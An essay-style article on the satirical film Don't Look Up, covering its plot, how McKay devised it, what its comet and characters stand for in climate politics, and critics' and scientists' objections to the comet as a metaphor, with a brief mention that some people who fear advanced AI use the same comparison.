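# Don't Look Up: the comet satire and its use in warnings about climate change and AI

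## What is Don't Look Up, and why does it use a comet?

*Don't Look Up* is a 2021 American satirical film written and directed by Adam McKay, previously best known for *The Big Short* and comedies such as *Anchorman*. He devised the story with the journalist David Sirota. Two astronomers discover a comet that will hit the Earth in about six months and end human civilisation. They warn the president, a newspaper and a morning television show, but nobody with power acts on the warning properly, and the comet hits. McKay meant the comet to stand for climate change. The film had a limited cinema release from 10 December 2021 and reached Netflix on 24 December, where it became one of the service's most watched films. Critics were divided, and some found it smug.

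The film's title has since become a phrase for ignoring a plain warning. McKay told Robinson in *How 'Don't Look Up' Powerfully Exposed the Absurdity of Climate Inaction* that when people see absurd news coverage of the climate, they now call it a "Don't Look Up moment". People who use the phrase are claiming that society treats a real danger the way the people in the film treat the comet.

Some people who fear advanced AI make the same comparison, often with an asteroid in place of the comet. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would be an existential risk without alignment, and that the public and its leaders are dismissing the warning. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

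### The plot

Kate Dibiasky (Jennifer Lawrence), a doctoral student in astronomy at Michigan State University, discovers a comet while working at a telescope. Her supervisor, Dr Randall Mindy (Leonardo DiCaprio), celebrates with his students and works out the orbit on a board in front of them. When he sees the distance between the comet and the Earth shrinking towards zero, he wipes the board and sends everyone but Dibiasky home. The comet will hit in six months and 14 days, according to *‘Don’t Look Up’ Is the Perfect Satire for Our Current Moment* (Sherman, 2021). It is between five and ten kilometres wide, large enough to cause a mass extinction. Dr Teddy Oglethorpe (Rob Morgan), who heads NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office (a real office), confirms the result and takes the pair to Washington. Planetary defence means finding objects that may hit the Earth and deflecting them.

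President Janie Orlean (Meryl Streep) keeps the scientists waiting for hours, then sends them away for the night. When they finally meet, Mindy puts the chance of impact at 99.78 percent. Her son and chief of staff, Jason (Jonah Hill), is relieved that it isn't 100 percent, and the president proposes calling it 70 percent. Concerned about the midterm elections, she decides to "sit tight and assess". Amy Mainzer, the astronomer who advised McKay on the science, described the misunderstanding behind scenes like this one to Cohen (2024), in *Meet Dr. Amy Mainzer, the Comet Consultant on ‘Don’t Look Up’*. Scientists use "uncertainty" to mean a known margin around a measurement, but in everyday speech the word suggests that nobody has any idea.

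The scientists then give the story to the *New York Herald* and appear on *The Daily Rip*, a cheerful morning show, in a scene that Democracy Now!'s *Don't Look Up* reproduces at length. A stage manager asks them to keep it light. They go on after an item about the pop star Riley Bina's break-up, and one of the hosts, Jack Bremmer (Tyler Perry), asks whether the comet could hit his ex-wife's house. Dibiasky shouts that the entire planet is about to be destroyed, and leaves. People online mock her and treat Mindy as a heart-throb. Time notes that the *Herald* also drops the story, after few readers click on the article and the White House disputes some of the details.

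Orlean changes course when a scandal breaks over her sexual relationship with her Supreme Court nominee. To draw attention away from it, she announces a mission to deflect the comet with nuclear weapons. The launch succeeds, but she calls the mission off in flight after Peter Isherwell (Mark Rylance) finds that the comet contains rare-earth elements worth trillions of dollars. Isherwell is chief executive of the technology company BASH and one of her biggest donors. The screenwriting site Save the Cat gives the figure as $140 trillion in its summary, though Isherwell says $30 trillion in the trailer. Under a new plan that nobody has peer-reviewed, BASH will use its own new technology to break the comet into 30 smaller pieces and recover them from the ocean.

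Mainzer treats this as the point where things go wrong. She told Hiar (2022), in *Meet the Bernie vet and comet hunter behind ‘Don’t Look Up’*, that most people in the story, including civil servants, want to do the right thing, but somebody with undue influence subverts the process. That is a fair description of the plot, though viewers never learn whether the nuclear mission would have worked.

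Mindy joins the administration as National Science Advisor and publicly supports the mining plan. Dibiasky tells a restaurant full of people what has happened, which starts a riot, and she stops protesting when the government threatens her. The public divides into people who fear the comet, people who expect jobs from it and people who think it does not exist; at one point 23 percent call it a hoax. Mindy eventually asks Isherwell how reliable the technology is, and Isherwell responds angrily. Mindy goes back on *The Daily Rip* and tells viewers that the administration has lost its mind and that he thinks everyone is going to die.

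Then the comet becomes visible from the ground. The scientists start a campaign under the slogan "Just Look Up" and call on other countries to act. Orlean answers with "Don't Look Up" and tells crowds at her rallies that the scientists want to keep them afraid. Russia, India and China, which she and Isherwell have cut out of the mineral deal, prepare their own deflection mission, but the spacecraft explodes on take-off. Orlean's supporters turn on her only when the comet is growing in the sky. BASH's launches fail as well.

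About 2,000 rich and powerful people, including President Orlean and Isherwell, leave on a spaceship. Mindy turns down a place on it and is having dinner at home with his family and with Dibiasky and Oglethorpe when the comet strikes off the coast of Chile. In a scene during the credits, the ship lands on a green planet 22,740 years later, and a birdlike animal eats Orlean.

### How the film began

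McKay's alarm about the climate built up slowly. Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* worried him, but for some years he assumed somebody was dealing with the problem. Then, while writing *Vice*, his film about Dick Cheney, he found that Cheney had played a large part in blocking action on climate under George W. Bush. He started asking scientists how bad things were. He told Hickman (2024), in *The Carbon Brief Interview*, that he kept expecting to reach a point where he could calm down a little, but never did. In *"Don't Look Up" director Adam McKay on the challenges of making movies*, by Roberts (2022), he also named as influences a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, and David Wallace-Wells's book *The Uninhabitable Earth*, which convinced him that he had to make a film.

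Finding the story was harder. In *Adam McKay sticks to his vision and blows up the world*, McKay (2022) recalled spending a year trying out many ideas, and he described three of them to Roberts. The first was an epic without dialogue, set 300 or 400 years from now, in which two teenagers cross a ruined America and swim over a drowned Chicago. In the second, set twenty years from now, most of the world goes to war with the countries and corporations that refuse to stop emitting carbon. In the third, submarine crews fighting over oil freeze beneath the Arctic and wake two centuries later in a society that has solved the problem. McKay worried that viewers would treat the first as more dystopian science fiction and see no connection with their own lives. The same doubt applies to the other two, since none of the three is set in the present.

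The idea came from an offhand remark by Sirota, a former speechwriter for Senator Bernie Sanders, while he and McKay were complaining about how little attention the news paid to the climate. In WUWM's radio interview *Adam McKay talks new doomsday satire movie, 'Don't Look Up'* (2021), McKay recalled the remark as "it's like a giant comet's about to hit Earth, and no one cares". In Los Angeles Times' *Why Adam McKay’s apocalyptic comedy ‘Don’t Look Up’ is a disaster movie* (2021), he thought it might have been a tweet. Sirota remembered an asteroid when he told the story on Democracy Now!, and McKay has sometimes said "asteroid" too.

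McKay laughed at the line, and that was a large part of its appeal. He told Roberts that people can only laugh together if they agree on what is real, and he thought his very right-wing relatives and his progressive friends would at least agree that the times were unhinged. Audiences also know how disaster films go, so he could get comedy out of breaking the pattern. He and Sirota began to imagine what would actually happen. In one discarded scene, a government shutdown keeps Congress from passing the asteroid bill. McKay said he knew they "had a movie" when they came up with the idea that companies would look for a profit in the comet and the government would abort the mission for their sake.

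McKay wrote a first draft in about three weeks at a house in Ireland. Several studio heads turned it down, and one told him it could not be made with that ending. McKay refused to change the ending. Hollywood had guaranteed happy endings for decades, and he suspected that people expected one for the climate too and were waiting for someone to rescue them. His example was Elon Musk, who, according to DiCaprio, had answered a plea about the climate by saying that technology would solve it. Other studios accepted the script as it was, and McKay chose Netflix for its worldwide reach.

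Mainzer's job was to make the threat believable. She is a professor at the University of Arizona and leads NEOWISE, a NASA mission that used a space telescope to look for asteroids and comets near the Earth. A comet suited the plot better than an asteroid because long-period comets fall in from the far edge of the solar system and pick up so much speed that astronomers may get only months of notice. A large asteroid is less likely to come as a surprise. Mainzer told Atkinson, in *The Real Science Behind the Movie "Don't Look Up"*, that astronomers already know of more than 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across, and that none of those poses a known hazard. They have found a smaller share of the long-period comets. She modelled the film's comet loosely on one that her team discovered in late March 2020 and that passed closest to the Sun in early July. She settled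 on a width of about nine kilometres, too small to destroy the planet but large enough to do to humans roughly what an earlier impact did to the dinosaurs.

The pandemic stopped production in March 2020, while McKay was scouting locations in Boston, and he left the script alone for about five months. He told the Los Angeles Times that when he returned to it, he decided it "actually isn't about climate change" and that its real subject was how badly people's lines of communication had broken down. He also found that some of his jokes had since come true. In *David O. Russell in conversation with Adam McKay* (Cole), he describes cutting a tax break for the richest 1 percent from the fictional comet-spending bill, because a real COVID spending bill had contained one and audiences would think he had copied it. The first draft had included comet denial as an exaggeration, and he gave it more room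 after watching the reaction to the virus. Mainzer also changed her mind, having thought when she first read the script that nobody would disbelieve a comet.

Viewers who see COVID in the film are partly right. The plot predates the pandemic, but the pandemic led to stronger denial scenes in the finished film. Filming ran from November 2020 to February 2021, and McKay's crew shot the restaurant riot the day after the attack on the United States Capitol.

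### What stands for what

In an allegory, characters and events each stand for something outside the story. Satire uses ridicule and exaggeration to expose foolishness or wrongdoing. *Don't Look Up* is both, in different parts. The allegory is mainly in the comet, which stands for climate change, a subject that The New Republic noted the film mostly leaves unmentioned. McKay called this thin disguise "Clark Kent-level". The film disguises the people around the comet even less, with a president who stands for presidents and a morning show that stands for morning shows. In an interview published by Netflix, McKay named the older political satires *Dr. Strangelove*, *Network* and *Wag the Dog* among his models for this approach.

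The film's scientists come closest to matching their real counterparts one to one. McKay told Brangham, Davenport and Thoet, in *In 'Don't Look Up,' director Adam McKay makes allegorical plea to follow*, that the film is "a direct allegory for climate" when the scientists fail to get a simple truth across. He and Sirota have confirmed some other matches in interviews, and journalists have inferred the rest.

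| In the film | In climate politics | Who makes the match |
|---|---|---|
| The comet | Climate change | Makers: McKay and Sirota |
| Mindy and Dibiasky | Climate scientists whom nobody heeds | Makers: McKay, to Brangham and colleagues |
| *The Daily Rip* | *Morning Joe*, a talk show on the American news channel MSNBC | Makers: McKay, to Robinson |
| The *New York Herald* | *The New York Times* | Reader: Time |
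| President Orlean | A mixture of Trump, Clinton, George W. Bush, Reagan and a little Obama | Makers: McKay, to the Los Angeles Times |
| Isherwell, the donor | Technology "oligarchs" whose rescue plans enrich them; also Facebook, Chevron and Shell | Makers: Sirota, on Democracy Now!; McKay, to the Los Angeles Times |
| Comet denial | Climate denial on the American right | Makers: McKay, to Roberts |
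| The slogan "Don't Look Up" | Trump's "MAGA" supporters | Reader: Robinson |
| The nuclear mission | The Green New Deal, a proposed programme of public climate spending | Reader: Robinson |
| The mining plan, a late technical fix | Companies that look for profit in a disaster | Makers: Sirota, on Democracy Now! |
| The mining plan again | Geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), or company-run climate schemes | Readers: Robinson; Time |
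| The escape ship | Oil companies and lobbying firms, which supply its passengers | Makers: McKay, to Roberts |

The parallels that McKay and Sirota have confirmed mostly concern people and their motives. Readers supplied the ones that tie a plot event to a particular climate policy. The difference matters most for BASH's mining plan, whose failure does not show that McKay rejects technical fixes in general. When Robinson suggested the parallel with geoengineering, McKay replied with a broader point about how incentives distort people's decisions. He also told Roberts that he was working with a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, on removing carbon dioxide from the ocean. His complaint about Musk was that people use the promise of technology as a reason to do nothing themselves.

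Some details in the film aren't symbolic. While the scientists wait at the White House, a general charges them for snacks that turn out to be free, and Dibiasky keeps puzzling over it for the rest of the film. In his conversation with McKay, the director David O. Russell interpreted the general as a symbol of the casual power of the military-industrial complex, and other viewers have had similar theories. McKay explained that he wanted a small thing that would stick in a person's head and distract them, even with a comet on the way.

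Both makers say the film is about how people react to a threat, and neither claims that a comet behaves like climate change. McKay calls global warming a hyper-object, something too vast and slow-moving for people to take in. He replaced it with a single concrete event, a substitution he called "a little cheat". Sirota told Hiar, "A comet is not climate change," and said the allegory was meant to show the biggest obstacles to climate action, not to cover all the science or the unequal effects.

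McKay's own explanation of why people have been slow to respond to climate change weakens that defence. When Brangham asked whether the slowness of climate change was part of the reason, McKay said he thought so, since humans are "wired to deal with immediate threats". If he is right, his choice of a comet removed one of the causes of the behaviour he wanted to show.

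## Does a sudden comet misrepresent a slow problem?

Many people who liked *Don't Look Up* still thought McKay had picked the wrong disaster. Nobody causes a comet, it arrives all at once, it either misses or kills everyone, and one space mission could stop it. Climate change differs on every count. When Brangham and colleagues raised the difference in speed, McKay gave his general answer that the film is about people's reaction, not the threat. Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist, agreed on the blog RealClimate that the mockery of how politicians handle science "transcends the specifics" of the comet. Peter Kalmus, another climate scientist, defended the film in the same way in the Irish Examiner's *I'm a climate scientist*.

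A satirist can invent any danger as long as the behaviour around it is recognisable, and many climate scientists recognised the behaviour in the film. But this defence covers only the differences between a comet and climate change that don't affect behaviour. If people neglect slow dangers for different reasons than fast ones, or if stopping warming takes different actions than stopping a comet, then changing the danger also changes how people react to it.

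### Speed

Rebecca Oppenheimer, an astrophysicist, made the case about speed in Scientific American's *Hollywood Can Take On Science Denial*. She watched the film at a private screening in Manhattan, heard McKay explain afterwards that he had wanted to make a film about global warming, and decided that he hadn't made one. A comet on a collision course may leave people six months, or more likely a few years. Global warming sets no date on which the last human will die. Oppenheimer also thought it unlikely to wipe out all life, which has come through large changes in temperature over 3.5 billion years. She admired the film anyway, as a film about planetary defence and an attack on science denial. The journalist Matthew Yglesias took a similar view in Slow Boring's *"Don't Look Up" and the cinema of existential risk*, where he matched the story to dangers that appear suddenly and do massive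 harm fast. (Whether AI is one of those is a separate dispute.)

A more serious worry than Oppenheimer's complaint about accuracy is that stories about sudden disasters crowd out stories about gradual ones. The idea behind it comes from the literary scholar Rob Nixon, who in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011) defines slow violence as harm that builds up unnoticed over a long time, a "delayed destruction that is dispersed across time and space". His examples include deforestation, toxic pollution and climate change. In the Marshall Islands, the United States set off 67 nuclear explosions between 1948 and 1958. Women there were still giving birth to babies who could live for only a few hours well into the 1980s, when few people elsewhere remembered the tests.

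Nixon argues that people usually think of violence as an immediate, spectacular event. News organisations favour disasters of that sort, so deaths that come decades later go uncounted. Politicians have little incentive to pay for prevention, because they will be out of office when it starts saving lives, so they treat environmental action as "critical yet not urgent". Nixon's book predates the film, but his argument applies to it, because McKay used a sudden disaster to draw attention to a gradual harm.

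Nixon's remedy supports McKay's use of a comet, though. Nixon wants writers to devise "iconic symbols that embody amorphous calamities" and to tell stories that give those symbols urgency, as McKay did with the comet. In *Laughing in the face of danger*, her review for Physics World, Hiscott (2022) pointed out that a comet is a visible object with a location and a time of arrival. By contrast, she was used to hearing on the news that warming makes disasters more frequent but that nobody can say whether it caused a particular one. Climate Outreach, a British climate communication group, said the comet made the film dramatic and easy to follow, and gave the audience enough distance from the real crisis for the jokes to work. McKay had also tried three stories that dealt with the climate directly, and had discarded them all.

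The sudden comet is better defended as a thought experiment than as a dramatic convenience. Quartz described the premise as the question of whether society could cope if climate change were plainly visible and hurtling towards the planet. On this reading, McKay removes the usual excuse, that the danger is vague and far off, and shows the institutions failing anyway.

A screenwriter can make institutions fail at will, so the thought experiment needs support from real life, and Schmidt offers some. He describes an old distinction between two kinds of dispute about science. In "tornado politics", everyone wants the same thing and only needs to hear the warning. In a dispute like the one over abortion, people disagree about values and new facts change little. Schmidt thinks the pandemic, and the way some companies behaved during a tornado outbreak in Kentucky, showed that even the tornado case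 involves conflicts of value. One of his readers, former National Weather Service forecaster John Pollack, added that men regularly sent their families to the basement and kept filming the tornado, and that a few of them died doing so.

So slowness can't be the whole explanation for inaction. The comet fairly represents the failures that fast and slow dangers have in common, such as distraction or donor influence, but it leaves out the failures that only slow dangers produce. For example, President Orlean delays because of the midterms, but the comet will arrive while she is still in office, so she lacks the incentive Nixon describes, which is to leave the consequences to a successor.

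The contrast between sudden and slow is also less clear than Oppenheimer suggests, because a gradual trend can do its damage through sudden disasters. The Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that, at more than half of the world's tide gauges, coastal flood heights that used to occur once a century would occur at least once a year by 2100. A climate advocate writing for Common Dreams offered a better astronomical image, in which small meteorites hit your town every day and keep getting bigger and more frequent.

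Some changes may be abrupt on a much larger scale. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system shifts into a new state, often quickly or irreversibly. The IPCC could not rule out such shifts, and gave a sharp increase in Antarctic melting and the dieback of forests as examples. Another possibility is the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards. The IPCC judged that a collapse would very likely shift the tropical rain belt south, weaken the African and Asian monsoons and dry out Europe. But it expected the circulation to weaken gradually, and had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Sea level rise is slower, and the IPCC expected it to continue for centuries to millennia.

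The writer and activist Bill McKibben said in The Weather Network's *There's a "comet" heading our way. Do you care?* that climate change "is a comet". The comparison is defensible for the worst, unlikely outcomes, but not for what scientists mostly expect. Even for the worst outcomes, nobody can say when they would happen.

### What a delay costs

Climate Outreach also objected that climate change is not "an all-or-nothing event". The advocate at Common Dreams agreed that there is no date beyond which all is lost and that every tenth of a degree matters.

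Warming is close to proportional to the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. The latest annual figure comes from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), which projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for the year, 38.2 billion from fossil fuels and 5.1 billion from deforestation and other changes in land use. Now suppose that governments have a plan for cutting emissions to zero and they put the whole plan off by a year, with emissions staying where they are in the meantime. The world emits one extra year's worth, so

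extra warming ≈ 0.45°C × 43.3 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.02°C

The likely range gives 0.012°C to 0.027°C. Ten years of delay would add about 0.2°C, and the tenth year would add as much as the first. (This counts carbon dioxide only. The damage may also grow faster than the temperature, since the IPCC finds that the chance of severe, unlikely outcomes rises as the world warms.)

An extra fiftieth of a degree is close to permanent, but it sounds negligible, which is part of the trouble with slow-onset harm, meaning damage that builds up over years with no single moment of impact. Bringing emissions to zero stops further warming but doesn't reverse past warming. Reversing it would require removing carbon dioxide from the air, and according to the Global Carbon Project, all the new removal technologies together, not counting tree planting, offset less than 30 minutes' worth of a year's fossil emissions.

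The familiar temperature targets are points along this line. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, puts the amount people can still emit at 150 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the present rate. The budget is 510 billion tonnes, or 12 years, for 1.7°C and 1,035 billion tonnes, or 24 years, for 2°C. Missing the 1.5°C target would not make it less valuable to meet the 1.7°C target.

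The calculation is different for a comet, which has to be pushed off course. The distance it shifts is roughly the change in speed multiplied by the time left, so halving the time doubles the push needed. A sideways push of one metre per second moves an object by about 6,500 kilometres in 75 days, slightly more than the radius of the Earth. *Orbital Deflection of Comets by Directed Energy* (2019) takes as its typical case Siding Spring, a comet that passed close to Mars 22 months after astronomers discovered it. With that much warning, a push of only about 11 centimetres per second would move a comet by an Earth radius.

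*Don't Forget To Look Up* (Lubin and Cohen, 2022), a paper by two physicists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes a case very like the one in the film. Astronomers find a comet ten kilometres wide six months before it hits. It is approaching at 40 kilometres per second and would release about ten thousand times the energy of all the world's nuclear weapons. Lubin and Cohen propose breaking the comet apart rather than pushing it aside in one piece. They would fire an array of penetrators, projectiles that bury themselves in the comet before their nuclear charges explode. If the fragments have spread far enough apart by the time they arrive, nearly all of them miss the Earth.

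In their scenario, the rockets leave five months before impact and travel at 10 kilometres per second. The comet is moving four times as fast, so it covers four-fifths of the distance between them, and the two meet one month before impact. The fragments then need to spread at five metres per second to clear the Earth even in the worst case, where the comet was going to clip the planet's edge. That takes energy equivalent to 1.24 megatons of TNT, including 0.22 megatons to overcome the comet's own gravity.

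Lubin and Cohen estimate that only 2.3 percent of a bomb's energy would go into moving material, a figure they consider very pessimistic. They base it on a 1962 test that blew a crater 390 metres wide in the Nevada desert. The first row of the table is their own case, and the other rows apply their formulas to later launches with the same rocket speed and efficiency.

| Launch before impact | Time left when the rockets arrive | Fragment speed needed | Energy needed (megatons) | Total bomb yield (megatons) | Mass of bombs (tonnes) |
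|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 30 days | 5 m/s | 1.2 | 54 | 13 |
| 2.5 months | 15 days | 10 m/s | 4.3 | 190 | 47 |
| 1 month | 6 days | 25 m/s | 26 | 1,100 | 280 |
| 1 week | 1.4 days | 107 m/s | 470 | 20,000 | 5,100 |

A launch one month before impact needs about twenty times as much explosive as a launch five months before. A launch in the last week needs roughly three times the world's nuclear arsenal. Rocket capacity would become a problem before the supply of bombs, because the 13 tonnes in the first row are about what one of NASA's largest planned rockets could carry at that speed. Lubin and Cohen also consider a film-style rescue in which a Space Shuttle meets the comet in low orbit 15 seconds before impact. The fragments would have to fly apart at about 1,000 kilometres per second, which would take about six million times the energy of the arsenal. These are straight-line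 estimates that ignore the comet's actual orbit, but including it wouldn't make the last case feasible.

With a comet, early delay therefore adds relatively little to the energy required. Even with unlimited warning, the mission would have to supply the 0.22 megatons needed to overcome the comet's gravity, so waiting until a month before impact raises the total only about sixfold. After that, the energy needed to scatter the fragments rises with the inverse square of the time left, and eventually no effort is enough, which gives "too late" an exact meaning. Once BASH's launches have failed, nothing more can be done, so it makes sense for Mindy to spend the evening having dinner with his family.

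Climate change has no single moment of impact. Somebody who takes the comet literally could wrongly think that a few more years of delay do no harm as long as the rescue comes in time, or that nothing more can be done once the world has passed 1.5°C. Tipping points complicate this, since crossing one could make a fraction of a degree of warming far more damaging than the last. But there are several of them, at uncertain temperatures, and losing an ice sheet would be no reason to stop protecting the forests. The objection that the comet makes climate change look all-or-nothing still stands, and it would be hard to find a defence of the film that addresses it.

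The historian Justin McBrien thinks this kind of framing has already harmed climate politics once. In a Sun Journal essay, he traces the use of comets and asteroids as stand-ins for climate disaster to the early 1980s. In 1980 scientists proposed that dust from an asteroid impact had cooled the Earth and killed the dinosaurs. Two years later others suggested that soot from a nuclear war might do the same, and the astronomer Carl Sagan made "nuclear winter" famous. McBrien credits the idea with helping the campaign for disarmament. But he argues that it also taught people to imagine climate change as immediate extinction, which left scientists open to accusations of raising false alarms, and that opponents such as the physicist Fred Singer went on to attack global warming models as they had attacked the nuclear-winter models. It is hard to know how much difference this made, because oil companies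 were about to spend so much on the same cause. It is easier to check *Don't Look Up* against his point that later disaster films offer either total extinction or rescue by technology, and give the audience no part in either.

### Who caused it

The historian Brian Connelly objects most strongly to the fact that people did not cause the comet. In Avidly's *A Comet is Not a Metaphor* (2022), he places the film in a line of disaster films that blame the end of the world on something outside human control, such as solar flares in *2012*, an earthquake in *San Andreas*, and an asteroid in *Armageddon*, where oil drillers save the planet. Connelly argues that a comet relieves people of their part in the crisis and of any need to live differently, and makes the crisis a question of whether governments can and will respond. He points to the characters' last supper, where they discuss shop-bought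 pie and Mindy's taste for good coffee, and Mindy reflects that they really did have everything. Connelly sees that abundance as the cause of climate change.

Other critics placed the blame more narrowly. Hiscott remarked that nobody set the comet on its course as a by-product of making money. Grist's reviewer, a climate journalist, thought McKay should have blamed oil companies instead of the media, because the companies had worked for years to play down the danger and had used the media to do it. Exxon, for example, spent money obscuring its own findings about warming. The reviewer argued that a story about a comet leaves almost no room for that history. Astronomers in the film have only just found the comet, so nobody can have spent decades hiding it.

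George Marshall, the founder of Climate Outreach, sees an advantage in using a comet, which is nobody's fault. He told DW that people can deal with climate change if the subject comes up without triggering their existing assumptions about it, and that arguments over who is responsible put many people off. But McKay weakened that advantage by keeping party politics in the film. Climate Outreach's own review called the president a thinly veiled Trump and doubted that such a caricature would bring people together.

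McKay does introduce human guilt in the second half, when Isherwell gets the deflection mission cancelled. But Isherwell is guilty of blocking a rescue from a danger he didn't create. Without him and Orlean, the comet might well have missed, whereas people would still burn oil without the worst oil executive, because they need it to get to work.

But Connelly goes too far when he dismisses clean energy as a way of preserving the modern life that does the damage, and traces the problem to the way people have lived for five centuries. CSIRO counts 40 economies that significantly reduced their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025 while they grew, up from 22 in the decade before. Together they produce only 26 percent of the world's fossil emissions, and global emissions have not yet entered a lasting decline, but their record shows that countries can cut emissions without giving up industry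 or everyday comforts. Grist's version of the objection is stronger than Connelly's. People caused climate change, and some of them profited from it and hid what they knew, but a story about a comet has no role for them.

### Who gets hurt

The comet hits off Chile and kills everybody. Hiscott said that climate change is already affecting many people who did the least to cause it, and will affect those most responsible more gradually. She would have liked the film to show more of this. Climate Outreach noted that the global south, where the worst effects of climate change will fall, hardly appears in the film.

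Sirota has admitted that the allegory leaves out the unequal effects of climate change, but every allegory leaves something out. McKay did include an escape ship for the rich and powerful, though it doesn't save the president in the end. The ship is a good joke about inequality, but it comes very late in the film.

The omission would matter little if it only made the film less complete. But unequal harm is one of the reasons for delay. Orlean and Isherwell gamble with their own lives when they cancel the mission, ship or no ship, so the audience has to see them as deluded or reckless. A rich country that puts off cutting its emissions is taking a different sort of gamble, since much of the loss will fall on people who live elsewhere or haven't been born. Its leaders can understand the science perfectly well and still delay. The United States did not test its bombs in the Marshall Islands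 because its officials doubted that bombs were dangerous. On this point the objection holds, and it reaches the reaction as well as the threat, which is the part McKay said he wanted to get right. (How far denial explains the delay at all is a larger question, which the next section takes up.)

### One mission or a whole economy

Quartz's reviewer thought the comet's biggest flaw was that a single technical operation could deal with it. If climate change were as simple as blowing up a comet, "it would be done already". The reviewer wrote that there will never be a button that fixes the climate, and that communities and companies will have to adapt and rethink their priorities for generations.

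The advocate at Common Dreams rejected the idea that stopping a comet is the easier job, because much of the work of replacing fossil fuels is easy and already under way. Lubin and Cohen's paper gives this view some support. Their plan requires nuclear charges that can survive hitting a comet at tens of kilometres per second, and existing thermonuclear weapons probably can't. An international treaty forbids testing new ones. Engineers also have little experience of steering anything into a target at such speeds. Lubin and Cohen conclude that the defence would work only "*if* we prepare ahead", with the weapons and penetrators ready long before anyone saw the comet.

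Lubin and Cohen's real example is NEOWISE, the comet on which Mainzer loosely modelled the film's. It came closest to the Earth about four months after its discovery, which is too little time to start a weapons programme. Planetary defence therefore has to be prepared in advance. It resembles climate policy because it requires years of dull spending on a disaster that will probably not happen in any given politician's lifetime. Lubin and Cohen estimate that impacts of this size occur about once in 100 million years. McKay left out this long preparation, which might have made a better allegory.

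A few thousand engineers and one willing government could deflect a comet while everybody else carried on as before. No single country could solve climate change that way. According to CSIRO, China produces 32 percent of the world's fossil emissions, the United States 13 percent, India 8 percent and the European Union 6 percent, so most of the problem would remain if any one of them stopped emitting tomorrow. In 2020, when governments closed offices and borders because of the pandemic, fossil emissions fell by 5.7 percent. That was a larger drop than in either oil crisis or the financial crash of 2009, but emissions then rose again. The Global Carbon Project reports that solar and wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. These technologies are now slowing the growth in emissions, but they spread through millions of separate purchases.

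This objection also holds, and it gives a reason for hope that McKay's story can't show. Grist's reviewer noted that there are far more chances to limit climate change than the film's single mission. Climate Outreach liked that the film argues for government action over small changes in people's habits, but pointed out that its heroes are powerless even after they organise. Dibiasky and Mindy make one demand of one president, and when she refuses they have nothing left to try. Climate campaigners who lose the argument in Washington can still win it elsewhere, such as over a power station in Ohio or Delhi.

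## Does the film explain inaction correctly?

In *Don't Look Up*, nobody has an honest reason for leaving the comet alone. The hosts of *The Daily Rip* want a cheerful show, the editors of the *Herald* want clicks, and President Orlean wants to get through the midterms and later to please a donor. Mindy enjoys being famous and tells himself he can do more good inside the administration. McKay told Robinson that he had left out a layered analysis of why people fail to act on the climate because "it's not complicated; it's ridiculous".

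Denial plays a smaller part in the film's account of inaction than the title suggests. *The Power of Don’t Look Up Is in the Details* (2022), a socialist review in Under the Paving Stones, notes that Orlean and Isherwell need her slogan to distract people from the mining plan, and that it doesn't come from ignorance of science. McKay also mainly blamed money when he spoke to The New Republic. He said scientists should warn leaders, and leaders should care at least somewhat about the public, but donors' money has broken that arrangement. He didn't know what anyone could do about it until somebody got the money out of politics.

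If he is right, a well-informed public with honest politicians would cut emissions quickly. The writers who disagree with him accept that deniers and corrupt politicians exist, but doubt that getting rid of them would solve most of the problem.

### Critics and climate scientists

Film critics were split. Rotten Tomatoes counted 56 percent of 305 reviews as positive, and Metacritic's weighted average of 52 reviews was 49 out of 100, which is unusually low for a film with a Best Picture nomination. McKay told Hickman that he had guessed the film's percentage to within two points. He had also turned down a cut that critics would have liked better, because he wanted big laughs from a worldwide audience.

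Several hostile reviewers found the film smug. David Rooney of The Hollywood Reporter called it "insufferably smug" and thought it trivialised the crisis. Charles Bramesco wrote in The Guardian that McKay states the obvious from "a position of lofty superiority", which would put off anyone who still needed persuading. In The Sociological Review, Katherine Cross accused McKay of flattering liberals who like to think they are the only sane people left.

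Climate scientists and campaigners were much kinder to the film. Kalmus, in the Irish Examiner, called it the most accurate film he had seen about society's "terrifying non-response to climate breakdown". The climatologist Michael Mann described it as serious commentary posing as comedy. The environmental campaigner George Monbiot thought journalists had savaged it because it was about them. Monbiot had been through a scene like Dibiasky's, which Robinson recalled in his interview with McKay. He broke down in tears on a British morning show when asked whether activists were hurting their own cause, and the tabloids called it a cringeworthy meltdown.

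The scientists' praise is good evidence that the television scenes are accurate, because people who have spent years giving warnings that nobody heeds can judge whether McKay got the experience right. It is much weaker evidence for the film's account of politics, since those scientists don't necessarily know why governments act as they do.

The best answer to the charge that the film is contemptuous of ordinary people comes from The Wire Science's *‘Don’t Look Up’ and the Maddening Reality of the Climate Crisis*, which looks at what they do when somebody tells them the truth. The customers in the bar are horrified and then furious. Yule, a young Christian played by Timothée Chalamet, casually assumes that there is no comet but changes his mind after some gentle persuasion. A man in a red hat at a "Don't Look Up" rally looks up, sees the comet and shouts that the politicians lied to him. In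 *Don’t Look Down! (A review of Don’t Look Up)*, Wright (2022) listed an academic, the head of NASA, several Nobel laureates and a billionaire among the characters who mislead the public. He also thought that McKay spreads some of the blame to nearly everybody, since most Americans in the film prefer celebrity gossip to news about the comet.

So the plot is less condescending than the jokes. Still, Bramesco worried about how Trump voters would take the film, and a viewer who sees people at that rally wearing hats like his may not watch long enough to learn that McKay blames the elites.

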